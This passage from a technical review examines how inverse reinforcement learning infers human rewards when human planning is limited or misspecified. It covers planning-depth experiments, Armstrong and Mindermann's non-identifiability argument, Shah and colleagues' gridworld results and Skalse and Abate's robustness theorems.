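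*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which choosing what to think about is itself a decision problem. Suppose someone has a plan worth 5 and can examine one alternative, which is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. Examining it improves the choice only if it is worth 10, so the expected benefit is ¼ × (10 − 5) = 1.25. The search is worthwhile if that benefit outweighs the effort. If the existing plan were worth 10, the alternative could not be better, so there would be no reason to examine it.

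Researchers can observe how people plan by hiding the payoffs until participants click on them. In one experiment, 95 people planned three-move routes through a branching web and had to wait three seconds after each click. On average, they earned 0.92 points less than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. About 81.5% of their clicks extended a route that looked at least as good as any other so far. They were more likely to stop clicking when the best route looked much better than the next best.

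Another 298 people did a version in which the location of the largest payoffs varied between groups. People tended to compare first steps when these payoffs were at the start of each route, but when they were at the end, people followed a route through small early losses to see the later payoffs. Clicking makes search visible, but it also spares people from remembering what they have found, so they may search less efficiently when they have to do it in their heads.

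This flexibility seems to conflict with the reflexive pruning in the six-state task. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) suggests how the two could be reconciled. In its model, people use values they have already learned to judge where new information is most likely to change their choice, and search there. They will often skip a branch that begins with a large loss because searching it is unlikely to change their choice. But the paper's evidence comes from simulations, and a fully efficient planner should have pruned less when pruning meant forgoing more reward.

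If the expected benefit determines when people stop searching, the reward determines which plan is best and also influences how hard they look for it. The latent inference budget model used for mazes and chess draws its budgets from a distribution that does not depend on the reward, so it would predict the same amount of search if every payoff became ten times larger. But chess players do seem to adjust how much they search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games in which players spent more time on positions where further search was more useful, and stronger players did this more.

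In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar adjustment in puzzles. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and players had to plan for up to eight gems at once. The analysis covered 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

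Researchers compared the number of gems people collected before first turning back with the number collected by eight simulated planners, which considered from one to eight gems at a time. In each group of puzzles, the planner that matched people most often was the one that considered only as many gems at a time as a solution required. Doubling the points did not change this pattern, so there was no sign that people planned further ahead for a larger reward.

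When the simulated planners could also make random moves, they fitted the data better, but adaptive depth could no longer be distinguished from always planning for eight gems. The fitted noise was also higher in puzzles that required deeper planning. People might therefore plan equally far ahead in every puzzle and make more mistakes in the hard ones.

The players also preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when those points were not on the shortest path. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that this keeps more options open. A learner that assumed people take the shortest path might instead infer that they enjoy visiting such points.

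### Practice and individual differences

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row. It then extends the most promising line of play, discards moves that look much worse than the best one, and stops at random. It also overlooks some patterns, to represent lapses of attention. In games between 40 people, it correctly predicted 40.8% of moves that were not used to fit it.

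Another 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their fitted planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose by 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and better attention for 46. Players moved faster in later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from taking longer. Depth also increased by about one move per hundred games among 1,000 people who played a mobile version in their own time.

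When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their fitted search depth increased with the time limit, but their playing strength did not. According to the fitted model, people overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper. A demonstrator model that limited only depth would not account for these oversights. If a player with plenty of time missed an obvious winning move, a learner using that model might infer that the player did not want to win.

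Felso et al. (2022) used IRL to measure how readily individuals plan ahead. They recorded the steps people took while planning, then inferred each person's costs for mental effort and planning depth. The unknown reward here governs thinking, not the payoff of the task. In Felso's dissertation, an experiment that manipulated people's planning costs could reliably recover individual differences in the depth cost for around 70% of people. Ordinary demonstrations are likely to be less informative about this cost because they show only people's actions, not their planning.

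### Does fitted depth measure planning?

Researchers can learn little about a person's search from their choices alone. One display in the clicking experiments allowed eight routes but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks. When researchers infer planning depth only from the chosen route, the estimate depends heavily on which other factors their model includes.

Habit is one alternative explanation. In the six-state task, one move lost 20 but often led to a gain of 140. When people had only one move left, they could not reach the large gain, and the other button would have gained 20, yet they took the losing move about 40% of the time. A learner that saw only these choices might infer that people liked the state the losing move led to. Huys and colleagues accounted for the choices by adding a learned attraction to states that had usually been followed by gains. The extended model matched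 91% of choices, and the evidence for pruning remained. A model based purely on habit did much worse than the planning model that could stop searching after any move.

Kuperwajs and colleagues note that in a well-known two-step task, researchers can mistake sophisticated habits for planning, or mistake planning for habit when the person has wrong beliefs about the task. The three-stage task extends that design, so its estimates may be open to the same errors.

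A player can also seem to search deeply because they are good at judging positions. Someone who sees at a glance that a position is winning may choose the same move as someone who calculates five moves ahead. van Opheusden and colleagues found that their fitting method could separate depth from the values given to patterns on the board, for the patterns in their model. They also compared 22 alternative models, and the link between expertise and depth held across different versions. But they could not rule out that people use patterns the model lacks.

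Response times and eye movements provide further evidence beyond the chosen moves. The amount of search in the fitted model correlated with response times at 0.35 on average. The squares in the model's search matched where ten players looked, with an average correlation of 0.54. These correlations support the idea that people search in roughly this way, but leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

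Researchers can also look for what a planning model misses by comparing it with neural networks. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses networks trained on a very large set of games to estimate how predictable people's moves are. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, such comparisons have led to additions to the four-in-a-row model, including a bias in opening moves and changes to endgame decisions.

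The changes in planning depth are better supported than the absolute numbers. The four-in-a-row model usually gave estimates of four to six moves, more than players reported. Because the model stops at random, it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stopped once further search was unlikely to change the decision gave lower estimates, but its stopping threshold could not be determined exactly from players' choices. Estimated depth still increased with expertise across a range of thresholds.

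### Using a measured depth in another task

That uncertainty matters when a learner needs a specific planning depth. Suppose a researcher measures a depth of five in four-in-a-row and uses it for the corridor demonstrator, who can see only three steps ahead. In layout A, the large prize is five steps away, so the learner assumes the demonstrator saw it and chose the small one, and infers that the large prize is worth at most 1.37 times as much as the small one. It would make the same error by assuming unlimited foresight.

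The studies do not even count depth in the same units.

| Study | One step of depth |
|---|---|
| Huys and colleagues | One button press |
| Keramati and colleagues | One stage of the task |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | One move by either player |
| Eluchans and colleagues | One more gem, however far away |

Someone who plans for five gems may be planning a path of twenty squares. If a learner treated this as a horizon of five squares, it could wrongly infer that the person likes the squares on the way to a distant gem.

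Differences in practice also limit how far findings generalize. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of beginners with an expert model that searches about five moves deep. The expert model's search settings come from people who had played four-in-a-row for hours, whereas the title describes how people approach a new game. Even repeating a test may give a different result, because parameters estimated from laboratory tasks often vary between sessions, as Kim and colleagues point out.

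It is safer to measure people's planning in the environment where the learner will infer the reward, with similar time limits and practice. The researcher could assign people several known rewards there and check whether one planning model explains their choices under all of them. If the fitted planning depth changes with the assigned reward, the learner can't assume a fixed depth when the reward is unknown.

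## Learning the demonstrator's planner from data

Models of noise, a short horizon or a small search budget each describe one limit, with a few parameters for the learner to fit. Real people probably have several limits at once, including some that nobody has thought to model. A learner could instead treat the whole planner as unknown and learn it from behaviour along with the reward. This is difficult because many different combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.

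### Five explanations of the same turns

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the learner knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, so it would gain nothing from further observation. The learner looks for a planner and a reward such that the planner turns the reward into that policy.

Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because the planner can ignore the reward and simply output the observed policy. For the corridor demonstrator, all of these pairs fit:

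| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks three steps ahead and picks the best plan | Small prize 2, large prize 10 |
| Looks three steps ahead and picks the worst plan | Small prize −2, large prize −10 |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the demonstrator makes, 0 for any other |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the demonstrator makes, 0 for any other |

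The large prize is better than the small one only in the top row. All five rows predict the same moves in every possible layout, so more varied observation would not help tell them apart, although it often helps with the ordinary ambiguity of rewards.

An assistant that cannot tell these rewards apart cannot rule out high regret by acting cautiously. For any policy, the regret under a reward and the regret under its negation add up to the gap between the best and worst possible return, so at least one of the two regrets is half that gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

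### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program for the demonstrator's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any pair that fits also yields a program for the behaviour, which runs the planner on the reward. If that step takes 10 bits, no pair can be shorter than 990 bits. Now wrap the 1,000-bit program up as a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward of zero everywhere. If the wrapping takes 20 bits, this pair is 1,020 bits long, within 30 bits of the shortest pair possible. The two pairs based on immediate reward are almost as short, for the same reason. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which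 the true pair has the shortest name of all.)

Thirty bits may matter, because a prior that halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit would favour the shorter one by a factor of about a billion. But the negated pair may not be longer. A program that picks the lowest score is no harder to write than one that picks the highest, and reversing the signs of a reward function adds almost nothing to its length.

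Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner does not help, because the fixed habits are paired with the simplest possible reward, and a planner that looks only at immediate reward is about as simple as a planner can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the problem remains if the measure of complexity includes running time.

To show that a preference for simplicity would mislead the learner, they also need the premise that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these alternatives. They give three reasons for it. First, a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias, such as how much further an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so choosing one set of judgements adds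 information that the behaviour does not contain. Third, people have long looked for a simple method of separating goals from mistakes without finding one.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this last premise a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. Human behaviour is very complex, so a reasonable pair could also be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. In the corridor, two prize values and a three-step limit are much shorter to write down than a list of moves for every possible layout. The shortest planner with fixed habits would then have to contain the true pair, which would make the planner slightly longer than the pair alone.

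Even if that objection succeeds, the negated pair remains, so the learner still has to assume that the demonstrator seeks reward rather than avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Such assumptions concern which rewards are plausible or what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and they cannot be learned from observation. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

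### Perfect prediction is not enough

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, makes a similar point informally. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open.

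Models are usually judged by their accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate them. For example, a perfect model of the corridor demonstrator goes left in layout A. To do better, an assistant needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn this from the model's accuracy. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction, arguing that we should attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, rather than to predict what they will do.

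Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people come close to acting rationally. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also raises the possibility that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person really wants has no well-defined answer, a problem that better data could not fix.

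### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and ask how little a learner has to assume to get around it. Their experiments combine three assumptions.

One assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. If the corridor demonstrator looks three steps ahead in one layout, it should do the same in the next. This discourages explanations that require a new quirk for every layout, but it isn't enough, because a demonstrator could also minimise reward consistently. It is also a strong assumption, since people often have special tricks for particular tasks. Shah told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that he could not formally define "the same way". The difficulty is that a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the researchers used one neural network for all environments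 and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

The assumption also excludes people whose planning improves with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning a demonstrator's faults treats the demonstrator's policy as fixed.

Another assumption is that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. If a researcher offers prizes known to be worth 2 and 10, and the demonstrator still goes left in layout A, it cannot be planning perfectly. If the researcher then swaps the two prizes in layout B and the demonstrator changes direction, it is going towards the better prize rather than following fixed habits. The learner can then apply what it learns about the planner to tasks where it doesn't know the reward.

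Someone's true reward is harder to know outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If a person cares about the expected value of outcomes, two tickets with separate chances of the same prize are almost exactly twice as good as one, whereas $200 may be less than twice as good as $100.

A learner that doesn't know any of the rewards can instead assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This rules out a demonstrator that minimises reward, but it can also leave the original error uncorrected. Perfect planning fits the choices in layouts A and B exactly, but with the wrong prize values, so a learner that starts from perfect planning and changes its planner only to improve the fit would keep those wrong values.

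### A neural network as the planner

Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network to learn a planner. Ordinary value iteration gives every square of a grid a value and updates it repeatedly from the values of the squares one move away. In a gridworld, one move leads only to a neighbouring square, so convolution, an image-processing operation, can combine the neighbours' values. Another standard operation, max-pooling, picks the best action. The network stacks several rounds of these two operations and learns the numbers they use, so it can also learn a distorted way of planning.

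Every operation in the network is smooth enough for gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error. Here the error is low when the network gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Gradient descent can adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

Shah and colleagues built two algorithms from these steps. Algorithm 1 trains the planner on tasks where both the reward and the demonstrator's policy are known, freezes the planner, and then searches for the rewards that would make the planner reproduce the demonstrator's policies in the remaining tasks.

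Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is near-optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses that planner to make an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior better. Only the initial training on the optimal agent keeps the planner close to optimal.

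The tests used random 14 by 14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. One simulated demonstrator was optimal, and another was myopic, with a short planning horizon. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, so their preferences shifted over time. One of these failed to anticipate the shift, and the other planned around it. Of the last two, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed and the other was underconfident. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

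Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one gridworld. Algorithm 1 had the true rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 inferred rewards without the true ones, but initially trained on another 7,000 policies simulated from an optimal agent.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. The imperfections of a neural-network planner therefore affected all four methods. In a further comparison, the researchers used an exact planner and assumed near-optimal behaviour.

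### What the gridworld tests found

The table below shows scores as percentages of the maximum reward. It includes Shah and colleagues' overall averages and their results for the myopic demonstrators. It also includes separate averages for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise, calculated from their individual results.

| Demonstrators | Network assuming optimality | Network assuming Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | Exact planner |
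|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Six without noise | 86.6% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Six with noise | 47.4% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 85.8% | 48.1% |
| Myopic, without noise | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Myopic, with noise | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |

(For Algorithm 2, the table uses the version that adjusts planner and rewards together, which is how Shah and colleagues define the algorithm. Their text gives its score for optimal demonstrators as 86.2%, but their full results list that number under a variant that adjusts the two in turn, and give 88.5% for the joint version.)

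On average, learning the planner produced better rewards than assuming the wrong one, which is direct evidence about the inferred reward and not only about prediction. But the advantage over assuming optimality came almost entirely from noisy demonstrators. Six demonstrators behaved systematically, without noise, and five of these were biased. For these six, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimality, and the exact planner beat them all.

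The myopic demonstrators show the same pattern. Without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality. With noise, Algorithm 1 scored 95.6%, against 90.8% for assuming Boltzmann rationality and 77.7% for assuming optimality. The noisy demonstrator may have been easier to learn from because its action probabilities show how much better it considers one move than another, while a demonstrator without noise reveals only its favourite move. The learner saw these probabilities exactly, which would not be possible when observing a real person.

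Learning the planner helped most with noisy demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically. When such a demonstrator did not foresee its own changes of mind, Algorithm 1 scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption, which models only noise.

Without the near-optimal start, the impossibility result held in practice. The average score fell to 2.6% when the algorithm adjusted the planner and rewards together, and to −3.9% when it adjusted them in turn. Positive and negative rewards were about equally common, so acting on a random reward would also earn roughly zero. The joint version scored 2.6% for every one of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator it learned from. A planner that depends little on the reward, like the one with fixed habits in the corridor, would explain why this version still predicted an optimal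 demonstrator's moves better than any other method.

Shah was surprised that Algorithm 1 did only slightly better than Algorithm 2, because he had expected known rewards to help much more. He and his colleagues suggest that most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, so Algorithm 2 started from a good guess that Algorithm 1 did not use.

### Where the gain went

When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the exact planner with a learned neural network lowered the score from 98.1% to about 87%. That loss of about 11 points is slightly more than the 9.8 points Algorithm 1 gained on average by learning the planner instead of assuming Boltzmann noise.

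Errors in the planner turn into errors in the reward because the learner infers whatever reward makes the network behave like the demonstrator. The network had only ten rounds of value iteration, and each round carries reward information roughly one square further. If the demonstrator walks to a prize fourteen squares away, the network may reproduce the first steps only if the learner also assigns reward to a nearer square. Shah confirmed to Filan that he thought the network was too shallow to represent optimal planning on these grids. An earlier version learned badly until he added another layer to the part that processes rewards.

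The exact planner, however, averaged only 48.1% for noisy demonstrators because it treated their slips as deliberate. It scored 8.7% for the demonstrator whose only fault was Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need something between a fully flexible planner and a fixed assumption, at least until neural-network planners improve.

These scores all depend mostly on finding the most rewarding square, so a learner could misjudge most of the other squares and still score well.

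Filan asked whether the variety of human biases might be a reason to use the Boltzmann model after all, since it assumes so little. Shah had come to mostly agree. A useful model needs to give some probability to every action and more probability to better ones, and the Boltzmann model does both. He added that using it would still lead to wrong inferences when people make consistent mistakes.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

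A learner does not have to learn a planner if its training demonstrations come with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. Algorithm 1 uses the same kind of data, but it has to approximate the demonstrator well with a planner and then successfully search backwards through that planner for the reward.

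Schwarzer and colleagues reran the gridworld tests 30 times with all twelve demonstrators. Their method matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every one and came close to the maximum score. They suggest their method does better because it avoids the imperfect planner. The comparison supports this, since the network had no built-in knowledge of planning. It also suggests that the demonstrators' behaviour contained much more information about their rewards than Algorithm 1 extracted.

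They prove that, under certain conditions, the predicted reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour, weighted by how likely each one is. Acting on this average earns the highest expected return possible given that behaviour. Suppose that in the corridor the small prize is always worth 2 and the large one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1. In layout A, the demonstrator goes left in either case because it cannot see the large prize. The network would learn to value the large prize at 5.5, so an assistant would go right, for an expected return of 3.25 instead of the 1.62 from going left.

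The guarantee holds only if the people the assistant later meets behave like those in the training data. Suppose it meets a far-sighted person who goes left in layout A because the large prize is worth only 1 to them. The network still predicts a value of 5.5, since it has learned that a left turn is unrelated to the large prize's value. The assistant therefore goes right and collects 0.59 instead of 1.62.

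Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

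In a simpler reaching task, consistent errors did less harm than heavy random noise. If the arm always reaches towards the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn to reverse the error, but it can't recover information lost to noise. Limited search should also do less harm when it is consistent, because a demonstrator who always overlooks distant prizes is predictable. However, no method can recover the value of a prize that never affected the demonstrator's behaviour.

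The method needs a lot of labelled data. In the main robot experiments, it used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, policies for the pick-up task closed only 2% of the distance when the demonstrations were poor. The inferred reward was sometimes badly wrong in situations the labels did not cover, so a policy could earn a high inferred reward without reaching the goal. The labels came from a simulator, and nobody has such labels for what people want in daily life.

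### Small families of planners

Another compromise is to use the data to choose a planner from a small family whose members differ only in a few faults specified in advance. Models that infer a discount factor or a search budget along with the reward already do this for one fault at a time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) combines several planning imperfections in one model. It studies language models playing three games in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. The reward depends on the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The planner has a discount factor, a probability of looking only one step ahead, a level of precision, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional lapses in which it chooses without regard to value. The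 learner fits these planner parameters together with the reward weights.

This model predicted choices in new situations better than versions that assumed optimal planning or left out some of the faults. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. Predicting across games is a stronger test than predicting within one, because a false preference that compensates for a planning error in one game should often fail in another.

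Abels and colleagues also had some outside evidence about the reward, because they instructed the language models to adopt 24 sets of priorities. The inferred rewards broadly reflected those instructions, with some differences between models and games. But when an inferred weight differs from the instruction, either the inference is wrong or the language model did not adopt the priority. The faults can also be hard to tell apart, since a player that gives no weight to the future and one that always looks a single step ahead behave identically in their model of the player.

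A small family of planners avoids the impossibility result by excluding strange planners. If it also excludes the demonstrator's real planner, the inferred reward has to account for behavior that the planners in the family can't explain. For example, none of the five faults above describes a demonstrator who searches until a budget runs out.

Neural networks cause fewer problems when they only speed up a planner that the researcher has already specified. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) uses them this way for simple tasks that combine perception and movement. A network learns the best response for a decision-maker with given beliefs, perceptual noise and costs, and the learner then infers those quantities from a person's responses. On simulated data, the estimates were very close to those from an exact solution, so inference can still be accurate with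 an approximate planner. The paper also found that a person's prior beliefs and costs can be difficult to separate, even when the learner has the right kind of model.

### Large models of human choice

Researchers now have far more data on human choices than Shah and colleagues could simulate. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training a 70-billion-parameter language model on records of psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the training data contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that Centaur predicted behaviour better than every specialised model its creators compared it with.

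Centaur comes closer than any earlier model to the table of human behaviour that Christiano imagined, and it has the limitation he described. Pirolli calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* likewise finds that such models do not specify a mechanism or explain how a person arrives at a choice. It also finds that model size does not limit a model's predictions in experiments like those it was trained on, so a larger model would not solve the problem.

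Psychologists use a two-step task to distinguish planning from habit. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur, when tested on this task, reproduced the mix found among people, some of whom plan, some rely on habit and some do both. But Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out the value of a first move from what might follow. An assistant that copied Centaur would reproduce the habits along with the planning, without identifying which to correct.

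Centaur might still be useful for inferring rewards. Experimenters set the payoffs in many psychology tasks, so its training data resemble the tasks with known rewards in Algorithm 1. A learner could describe the same task to Centaur with several different payoffs and see which payoffs make a person's choices most probable. Centaur would then serve as the planner, predicting behaviour from each candidate reward. Centaur predicts choices well, but rewards inferred this way may still be inaccurate, especially outside the laboratory, where people pursue goals that no experimenter assigned.

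### Evidence beyond the choice

Response times could add information about the reward that choices lack. In the standard drift-diffusion model, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes the evidence at time t as

S(t) = (r₁ − r₀)t + B(t)

where r₁ and r₀ are the rewards of the two options and B(t) is random noise that averages zero. The person chooses option 1 if S reaches ½ first and option 0 if it reaches −½ first. The resulting choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Because the noise averages out, the difference in reward equals the average final value of S divided by the average response time.

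Response times are most informative when preferences are strong. If the rewards differ by 6, the person picks the worse option about once in 400 choices, and if they differ by 8, about once in 3,000. A learner that saw only choices would need thousands of them to tell these cases apart. But the average response time is a quarter shorter in the second case, and a learner could detect that from far fewer choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that, for a common class of reward functions, the error of ordinary methods grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of methods that use response times grows only polynomially. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add little when preferences are weak, but do no harm.

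*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies learners that adapt to a new person from a few examples, without further training. It proves that no such learner can adapt to every possible person from choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people use response times to judge how strongly others prefer something, but notes that some of the formal guarantees depend on assumptions about the noise.

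All of these results assume the person is comparing both options. The corridor demonstrator in layout A sees only the small prize, so it can turn left at once. A learner using the drift-diffusion model would interpret this quick decision as a strong preference for the small prize, which would make the original error worse. A long pause is also ambiguous, since it could mean the two options are nearly equal or the person is searching further ahead. Response times therefore cannot replace a model of the planner. They also don't determine the sign of the reward, because the drift-diffusion model already assumes people tend to choose the better option.

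Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking at the planner itself. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

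Alice might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might easily tell which she was doing, but only if they knew that the quantity she calculates is her chance of winning, and quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

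## How reward error grows with error in the demonstrator model

IRL can still be useful with an imperfect model of human planning if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. According to one line of theory, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. According to another, the reward steadily improves as the model does, under certain assumptions.

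### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a demonstrator model as a function f that turns each reward into a policy. The demonstrator actually uses a different function, g. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy that g produces from the true reward R*, and looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R*)

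They call f robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal is not robust to any error in that assumption, by either standard. It takes the actions it sees in each state to be exactly the best ones, so if they are not, the inferred reward makes the wrong actions optimal.

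The Boltzmann-rational model is more forgiving. It preserves the optimal policies as long as the actions that the demonstrator takes most often in each state are the best ones, even if the mistakes don't follow the exponential rule. But it preserves the ranking of all policies only if the learner's one error is the value of β. (This result assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, so it doesn't contradict the harm that Ghosal and colleagues found from overestimating β with little feedback.)

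Suppose a walker passes two corners every day. A wrong turn reduces the walker's reward by 5 at the first corner and by 1 at the second. The walker turns correctly 60% of the time at the first corner, where the better route is hard to find, and 90% of the time at the second. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 recommends the correct turn at both corners, but it infers that a wrong turn reduces reward by 0.41 at the first and 2.20 at the second. An assistant that relied on these estimates and could help at only one corner would choose the second, where help is worth less.

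The three-step demonstrator in the corridor fails even the weaker condition. In layout A, the small prize is two steps to the left and the large one is five steps to the right, and the demonstrator takes the worse action every time. Reward inference with the Boltzmann model can therefore still work when the demonstrator is careless in many ways, but not when its search consistently misses the best option.

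### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A year later, they showed that even a small error in the discount factor may not lead to a similar reward, contrary to what they had presumed.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC distance to measure how similar two rewards are. This distance removes potential shaping from each reward, along with any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. It then scales what remains of each reward to length 1 and takes half the distance between the two results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and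 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. For most pairs of rewards it is close to 0.5, which means they are nearly unrelated.

If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. This holds for the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, and for any other model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping.

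The walker at the street corner shows how this happens. The snack bar is worth 4, the empty street 0 and the restaurant 10, and the walker's discount factor is 0.9. A right turn is therefore worth 9. Suppose the learner knows the value of the snack bar, and the walker's choices reveal that a right turn is worth 5 more than a left one. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it can choose any values for the street and the restaurant that make the right turn worth 9:

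| Inferred street | Inferred restaurant | Right turn at γ = 0.89 | Right turn at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 5.02 | 4.47 | 9 | 9.04 |
| 899 | −1,000 | 9 | −1 |

All three rewards explain the walker's behaviour equally well. But an assistant that plans with the third reward and the true discount factor turns left, which gives a regret of 5.

That reward is absurd, and a learner that preferred small rewards would choose the harmless one in the middle row. Reversing the turn requires a restaurant value below −500 when the discount factor is off by 0.01, and below −5,000 when it is off by 0.001. A limit on the size of rewards would therefore protect this walker from small errors. If the assistant instead plans with the learner's factor of 0.89, all three rewards lead it to the correct turn. The theorem also covers that case, but the true reward then has to be the extreme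 one.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single counterexample rules out robustness. They suggest that limiting the learner to a set of plausible rewards that includes the true one might avoid some of the negative results. In an extreme case from their earlier paper, the learner knows that only one transition has any reward. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, because it cannot affect which policies are optimal.

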